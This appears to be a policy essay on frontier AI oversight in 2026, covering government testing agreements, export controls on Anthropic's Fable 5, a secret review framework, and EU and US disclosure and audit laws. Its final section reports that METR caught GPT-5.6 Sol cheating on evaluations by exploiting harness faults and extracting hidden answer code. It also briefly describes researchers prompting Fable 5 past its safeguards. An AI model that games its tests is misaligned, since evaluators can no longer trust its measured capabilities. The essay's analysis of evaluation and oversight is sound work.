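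Officials who have made no commitments in advance can change a test quickly when models improve. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, gives this as a reason why the agency drafted its agreements with developers loosely. The FAA, by contrast, can take years to write criteria for a new kind of aircraft.

The company also keeps the decision to release, so a slow or mistaken official cannot keep a good model off the market. Early access is useful even without a pass mark, because a bank that gets a new model a month before the public can use it to find and fix security flaws in its own software. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede that such reviews take time and that officials who help choose the early users could favour some companies. They think the threat of AI-assisted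 cyberattacks justifies these drawbacks.

### The testing agreements

In August 2024 a small unit of NIST, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and according to MeriTalk the centre later renegotiated both agreements to match the new government's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

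Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after public release. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the tests can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released to the public.

CAISI is a small office for that much work. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) cites a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, which put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. The institute called the centre "chronically underfunded" and wanted Congress to give it $50 million to $100 million a year.

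Britain tests by agreement too. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. In late 2024 it published joint reports with its American counterpart on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 by attacking them in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government issued that directive despite the institute's testing.

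### The order that Trump called off

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model called Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. The company gave Mythos only to a few partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on future models of this kind. He wanted companies to release them only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

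The draft that followed Hassett's comparison contained no veto, although the comparison had implied one. Fortune (2026) reports that the draft would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, but SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the period as at least 90 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks relayed a fear within the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. But a few days earlier, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had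 urged him to make testing compulsory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that if the order were abandoned, officials would still involve themselves in AI releases by asking for access privately, on terms they set case by case.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with a 30-day window. Its section on frontier models is little more than a page long and gave officials 60 days to work out the details (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

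They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting other officials. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer may ask, while a model is still under development, whether the model will count as covered. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It may also work with the government to choose those partners.

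Under clause 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue if the government took 40 days instead of 30.

A developer can ask the government about an unfinished model, much as aircraft makers and drug companies meet early with their regulators, but it can learn only whether the government wants to examine the model. The order sets no criterion for release and does not provide for an official to find that a model has met one. Even a company that cooperates fully therefore has no decision to rely on if someone in government later becomes alarmed.

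The order is also narrow, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to make biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

Reactions to the NSA's role differed. An article in Just Security defended the government benchmark as a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but criticised the administration for refusing to make the review binding. An article in Tech Policy Press objected that a classified evaluation by an intelligence agency is not a safety review, because the agency learns what the model can do while the public does not. The objection has some merit, since an agency that carries out its own hacking operations has reasons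 to want a powerful model as well as to fear one.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to selected partners for defending their own systems. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch by attacking them, and no tester had found a method that defeated them across a wide range of tasks.

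At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

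The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of that concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

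If those tests were sound, the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and reproducing a few simple results does not show what the same trick would have achieved against harder targets. Anthropic responds that the trick unlocked none of the skills specific to Mythos, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

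Press accounts give different lengths for the episode, mostly because they count to different dates or round the figure. The controls lasted 18 days, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counts 19 days that the public was without Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks, which is too short for Fable but matches the wait for the first Mythos users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounded up to three weeks.

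Why the controls ended is less clear. The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department dropped them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, another developer could not tell whether Fable 5 returned because of the new classifier, Anthropic's promises, or an unstated conclusion that the alarm had been excessive.

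Even when the FDA withdraws a drug company's trial agreement, as it did Amarin's, the company gets written reasons and a right of appeal. In an emergency, a government can be justified in acting before it explains itself, especially when millions of people are using the product, but it should explain the standard once the emergency is over. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted it to rest on a statute and technical facts. It warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop every developer from releasing anything, since no company can yet make a model that nobody can trick.

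### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, when Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI showed the government the model and its launch plans in advance. The company then limited the launch at the government's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve these customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The criteria for approval were unclear. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had reservations about such previews but accepted the arrangement while officials were still developing the framework.

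On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites the report.

The government did not order OpenAI to wait, and a company might reasonably accept a short delay to stay on good terms with the government. But OpenAI chose to wait exactly two weeks after officials had taken a competitor's best model off the market. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and promised to work with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible.

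### The framework that nobody published

Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. Three days before that, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unknown how the review process would work, what counts as a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was voluntary. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

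Selected technology companies got a preview of the AI review framework in August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. The organisations argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers, because smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights were mostly left out of the preview. The framework was still secret as of 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

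The complaint that this arrangement favours large companies seems right, even though most small developers will never build a model good enough to be covered. A start-up that might build one has to plan for a review without seeing the terms, which its larger competitors have read. It also has fewer people in Washington who can call an official and ask about them. De Mooy, a policy consultant, makes a similar point about customers. When she wrote in August, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria for access. A bank with access could start fixing its software while a rival without it waited.

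Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the government accepted Fable 5 because of its classifiers, and that this kind of protection cannot work for an open model, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. If he is right, developers of open models might be unable to win approval even if they took part in the negotiations or had a published framework to follow.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises that moves in the opposite direction from June, towards what Trump called self-policing.

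Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, for example to make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it independently, and a committee of the board will read the findings of both and see that the company fixes any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

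The companies set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each was to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each was to have minimum internal standards in place and would aim to have its board committee meet. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they had any standards to audit against.

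Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six companies at the meeting. The accord also lets each company choose its own standards, so two auditors could approve very different levels of risk. Monitoring under the accord might still have helped with the July break-ins, but the accord does not define what a model must achieve before release.

### Is it licensing in effect?

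Conner charges that the administration now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Writers with very different politics reached similar conclusions. A 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary approval regime in practice. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

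Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a risk to military supply chains, and his main fear is abuse. He argues that without published rules, a president could quietly hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival launch, or give one political party early access before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

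The administration can answer that clause 3(c) of the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. It can add that it used export controls for an ordinary purpose, keeping dangerous technology from hostile states. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports official concern that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. Both companies also released their models to the public within three weeks of the restrictions.

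The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the answer harder to defend. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The American arrangement is not full approval by Carpenter and Ezell's definition. Fable 5 went on sale without permission and would have stayed on sale if officials had not acted, and OpenAI could lawfully have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Between 12 and 30 June, however, Anthropic did need a licence before a foreigner could use its models. The law gave the government the power to halt a model, and after officials had used that power once, a request was enough to hold back the next one.

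"Licensing in effect" therefore fairly describes how the two companies had to behave that summer. It is less certain whether the phrase describes the system since August, because both cases came before the framework was finished. A good framework could have replaced the improvised requests with a more orderly process, but the public cannot know whether this one did as long as its text is secret.

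### What a developer could know in advance

De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review these models before release. She judges the review by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could say which models it covers, how long it lasts, who gets early access, how to challenge a decision and what the public will learn. The table considers most of these questions for a developer that has read only the public documents, and adds the question of what result a model needs.

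| Question | What the developer could know | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model be covered? | Only cyber capabilities count, and it may ask during development | The threshold, which is classified |
| How long will the review take? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | What happens if officials want more time |
| What result is good enough? | Nothing | The pass mark, if there is one |
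| Who may use the model early? | It can help to choose the partners | The government's criteria for accepting them |
| What if it disagrees? | The order gives it no right to sue | Whether officials would give reasons or hear an appeal |

The developer in the invented example plans general release on 1 September. If it wants trusted partners to have the model from 1 August, a full 30-day review would have to begin on 2 July, two days after training ends and before its classifiers are finished. The dispute over Fable 5 was about a way around its safeguards, and a test in July could not settle whether the example developer's safeguards would hold in September.

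The developer would also be guessing in January. It could forecast its model's success rate on the simulated network attack, as it would for *Certified Safe*'s training gate, but it would not know whether the NSA would start to worry at 5 per cent or at 50 per cent. Without a target for its safeguards, it might spend heavily on a classifier that officials considered unnecessary or too weak.

The government could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing secrets. De Mooy points out that it has long published the encryption strength or chip speed that triggers an export review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that each AI review end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons, and that the developer be allowed to release the model if the deadline passes without a decision. Defaulting to release would suit a voluntary scheme, but it would have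 the same weakness as the deadline in the 1938 drug law.

The government could publish a pass mark in the same way. A mark such as "fewer than 1 success in 10, over 200 runs with safeguards off" would reveal nothing about the simulated network, which could stay secret, as in the registered protocol. The NSA could then tell all developers in January what score they would need in July. It would lose some flexibility, because a developer that met the published mark would expect officials to explain any further request.

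## Requiring disclosure and audits instead of approval

A government that does not know what score a safe model should get could let the developer decide. The developer would publish its own criteria and test results, outsiders would check them, and officials would step in only if they had evidence of serious danger. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that roughly follow this approach.

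### The case against prior approval

The best argument for requiring disclosure and audits instead of approval is that no agency can yet define a safe model. An approval regulator would have to limit how well a model may score in simulated attacks before anyone knew how those scores relate to real damage. If the limit were wrong, every developer would still have to spend money meeting it. A company that found a better test would need an official's consent to use it. Developers know their own models best, and if several publish their safety criteria, officials can compare them before writing their own.

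In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the government faces an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They support letting companies design their own risk management, provided that public bodies can verify what the companies claim. They also favour strong oversight and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models. They regard the present law as a first step. Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that promotes AI audits and wants them to be compulsory for every frontier developer, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

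Castro opposes prior approval on other grounds in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He compares models to software and publishing, where American law usually punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring permission first. He also expects approval to cause delays, because developers often work in cycles of months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He thinks that political disputes would influence technical decisions and that foreign developers would keep publishing models that anyone could download.

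The comparison with publishing suits a chatbot better than an agent that breaks into another company's servers. Castro illustrates delay with one of the slowest regulators, and a legal deadline would partly answer his objection. His warning about politics looks stronger after the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026. But officials used a power to halt, so the danger he describes seems to come more from unpublished criteria than from the timing of the decision.

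Castro would increase funding for CAISI, the government's testing centre, and would repair the insecure software that attackers exploit, but he does not propose audits in place of approval.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

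The Act does not set a standard that a model must pass. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. Most large Western developers signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, the developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of dangerous capability, describes the safeguards planned for each and states how much risk the developer will accept. The developer must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and send a full copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, within five business days of finishing it. A second document, the model report, covers one model and gives its test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.

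The model report is due by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the invented example, the developer could release its model on 1 September and deliver the full report on 22 September.

CSIS points out that the Act itself does not require outside evaluation. The code does call for it, but a developer can skip the evaluation if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

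Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may know about a model months before release and read the developer's criteria in advance, but the developer does not need its permission to release it.

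### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a report on that model that summarises its risk assessments.

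The company must then follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company chooses what to promise and can keep it vague. For example, a framework might refer to "significant" help with a cyberattack without giving a number. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail as one of the choices that California still has to make.

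New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Developers must also register with the state and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

According to CSIS, New York and California both came close to requiring outside checks. The first version of New York's bill included them, but lawmakers removed them after fierce opposition. California added a similar duty in July 2025 and dropped it before passing the law. A developer in either state need only disclose whether it used an outside assessor. Illinois made audits compulsory in SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this requirement the bill's main distinguishing feature.

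| Law | Who writes the criteria | When the regulator sees them | Must anyone approve release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, following the code's outline | Usually before release; the full model report may follow up to 15 business days after it | No |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | When the developer publishes its framework; the model report comes by release | No |
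| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | As in California, from 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, subject to outside audit | When the developer publishes its framework | No |

### What an auditor checks

An audit can test whether a developer followed its framework or whether the framework was good enough. Suppose the developer in the example promises to release its model only if the model succeeds in fewer than half of the simulated network attacks. If the model succeeds in 40 per cent and the developer releases it, the developer would pass the first kind of audit. The second kind requires the auditor to decide how much risk is acceptable, a judgement that opponents of approval doubt any agency can make.

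Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks, while only very large ones would also need an outside judgement on whether their safety practices were adequate. The bill defines a very large developer as one that took in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, so a smaller company with a dangerous model would not need the outside judgement.

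The organisations that judge adequacy would need a federal licence. To get one, an organisation would submit its tests and measurements to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have to find every element of its plan adequate. The government would approve the auditor's method, and the auditor would apply it to each model. The government would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage.

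The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This would be very hard to calculate, because an auditor would have to weigh a model's help with medical research or office work against a small chance of a disaster, with little evidence about the size of either. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

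Auditors would also want to keep their customers. For the compliance audits, the bill forbids developers to make payment depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule for its evaluators. But a firm with only a handful of possible clients still has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. That threat might keep auditors honest, but it depends on somebody discovering the failure.

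### Federal bills with a power to stop a model

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would impose duties much like California's and require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

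The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only three kinds of danger would count: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that its developer could no longer control. The Commerce Department would also need to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other agency could halt it on its own.

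The requirement for a judge would prevent a repeat of June's directive against Fable 5. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, but a court would also give other developers written reasons. The concern with the draft is its high bar. Baker Botts notes that no incident so far has caused widespread deaths or damage of more than $1 billion. The draft's test looks at future risk, so past incidents aren't decisive, but the government would have to prove the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

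Suppose the model in the example succeeds in 12 per cent of simulated attacks. Under an approval regime with a limit of 10 per cent, the regulator could refuse to approve it. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge that releasing the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a score on a simulated network would not prove that. The best argument against prior approval is that nobody can say what makes a model safe. If that is true, officials will also struggle to prove that a model is dangerous, which weakens a power to halt releases. An approval regime puts the burden of proof on the developer instead.

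The FRONTIER Act would use similar limits on deaths and damage but cover more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The main difference is that the commerce secretary could act without going to court first. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order based on a preliminary finding would last 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. Each order would state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

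These terms are better than those Anthropic faced in June, and the government could still act within hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third version. Stan, relaying a Reuters report from September, says it would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed how far the government's power would extend or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

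Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, attributes the delay partly to Anthropic. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but the objection is consistent with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated soon afterwards.

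### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed before the new Democratic majorities take over in January will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

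Trahan was already rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee, but he told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

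Disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws is a large obstacle. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had attacked a similar clause in the June draft that preceded the bill. He said it would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

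Anthropic's draft would override some state laws too. Yeni Şafak describes this as a contradiction, because the company said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if a law with such a high bar for intervention counts as strong.

### When the weights are public

A halt worked on Fable 5 because the model ran on Anthropic's own computers, but a halt cannot recall published weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model. It could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but the summary describes no power over anyone who had already downloaded one. The European Commission can order a recall, but it would also have trouble enforcing one against thousands of anonymous users, many of them outside Europe.

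The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification" of an existing model, which would require a new public report. But the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day, so a government that learned of a danger from the report would be too late to stop the release.

Castro would reply that an approval regime has the same gap, and he is right about foreign models, whose developers can publish weights without asking Washington. But prior approval could keep the first copy of a domestic model from getting out, which a halt after release could not do. A disclosure law could cover most of this gap with a waiting period for weights alone. If the developer had to publish its report 30 days before the weights, officials would have time to read it, test the model and seek an order. They would still have to prove the danger, and 30 days might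 not be enough under Anthropic's draft.

### Changing the criteria before release

A developer that sets its own criteria can also change them. Suppose the developer in the example publishes a limit of "fewer than 1 in 10" in January, and its model succeeds in 12 per cent of simulated attacks in July. The developer changes the limit to "fewer than 1 in 8", which the model meets, on 20 August and releases the model on 1 September.

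SB 53 would probably allow this. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might not see either until 19 September. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also allows 30 days to publish the reasons. Under the EU's code, the AI Office should receive the new framework by 27 August. That would leave it a few days to object, but the developer would not have to wait for an answer.

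Companies do revise such commitments, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, Anthropic had pledged in the policy to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (both February 2026). The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and issue regular risk reports.

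Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also found its old thresholds hard to apply, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. And it had expected governments to act faster. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

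Anthropic's reasons are serious, and it made the change openly. The pledge was about pausing development, and the revision does not show that Anthropic lowered a limit to get a particular model past it. Revising the policy also did not break California's SB 53, because Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with that law. But the episode does show that even a company that campaigns for AI safety may drop a self-imposed limit when keeping it becomes expensive.

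Both companies justified their flexibility by pointing to what rivals might do. A minimum standard for every developer in the country would remove much of that justification, and the FRONTIER Act's federal requirements for frameworks could provide that standard. The requirements would not remove competitive pressure from developers abroad.

A legislature could also limit when a developer may change its criteria, even if no one has to approve the model. It could copy aviation's rule on application dates and hold each model to the framework in force on the day its training began. The developer in the example could still rewrite its limit in August, but the new limit would apply only to its next model. To release the current model, it would have to bring the success rate below 10 per cent. If it had found a real fault in the test, it could ask for an exception and publish the July results with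 the request.

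## Can criteria be fixed before a model's capabilities are known?

Holding a developer to a limit it published in January protects the public only if the limit is still relevant in September. Supporters of early agreement think limits can stay relevant that long. Sceptics reply that a frontier model may have abilities nobody thought to test, and that even a good test can become too easy within months. Events in 2026 supported both sides, partly because a criterion combines several decisions, some of which stay valid much longer than others.

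### The harm, the threshold and the test

A regulator that sets the criterion "fewer than 1 success in 10 on the simulated network attack" has made three decisions. It has decided which harm to prevent, such as criminals with ordinary skills shutting down a hospital. It has chosen a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely, such as being able to take over a properly defended network without human help. It has also chosen a test for whether a model has reached that threshold, with one simulated network, one harness, a number of runs and a pass mark.

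The definition of harm should remain usable longer than any other part of the criteria. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, and that definition can stay the same however capable models become.

The threshold depends on conditions outside the model. If hospitals repair their software, a model needs more skill to do the same damage, and the threshold should rise. Such repairs tend to be slow, because thousands of organisations have to update their systems. If anyone can already download a model that can carry out the attack, a new model with the same capability adds less danger.

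The test goes out of date soonest, because it depends on how capable the models are and what was in their training data. A regulator could write the harm into law, review the threshold once a year and expect to replace the test for almost every generation of models. But the test is the part the developer most wants to know about in January, because its model has to pass it.

### How quickly tests age

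METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same harness (METR, 2026). The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

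| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the suite's reliable range |

If a regulator had agreed in January to approve any model with a time horizon below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by METR's usual method and failed by either of the other two. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The agreement could have fixed in advance how to count cheating, as the registered protocol did for crashed runs, but nobody can list every way of cheating. In a hacking test, counting all cheating as failure would probably be a mistake, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill being tested.

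METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence was weaker than a good measurement, and some of it came from the company being assessed, but the case shows that a threshold can remain usable after a test has stopped working.

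The suite had been close to its limits for months. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent, and warned that results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis.

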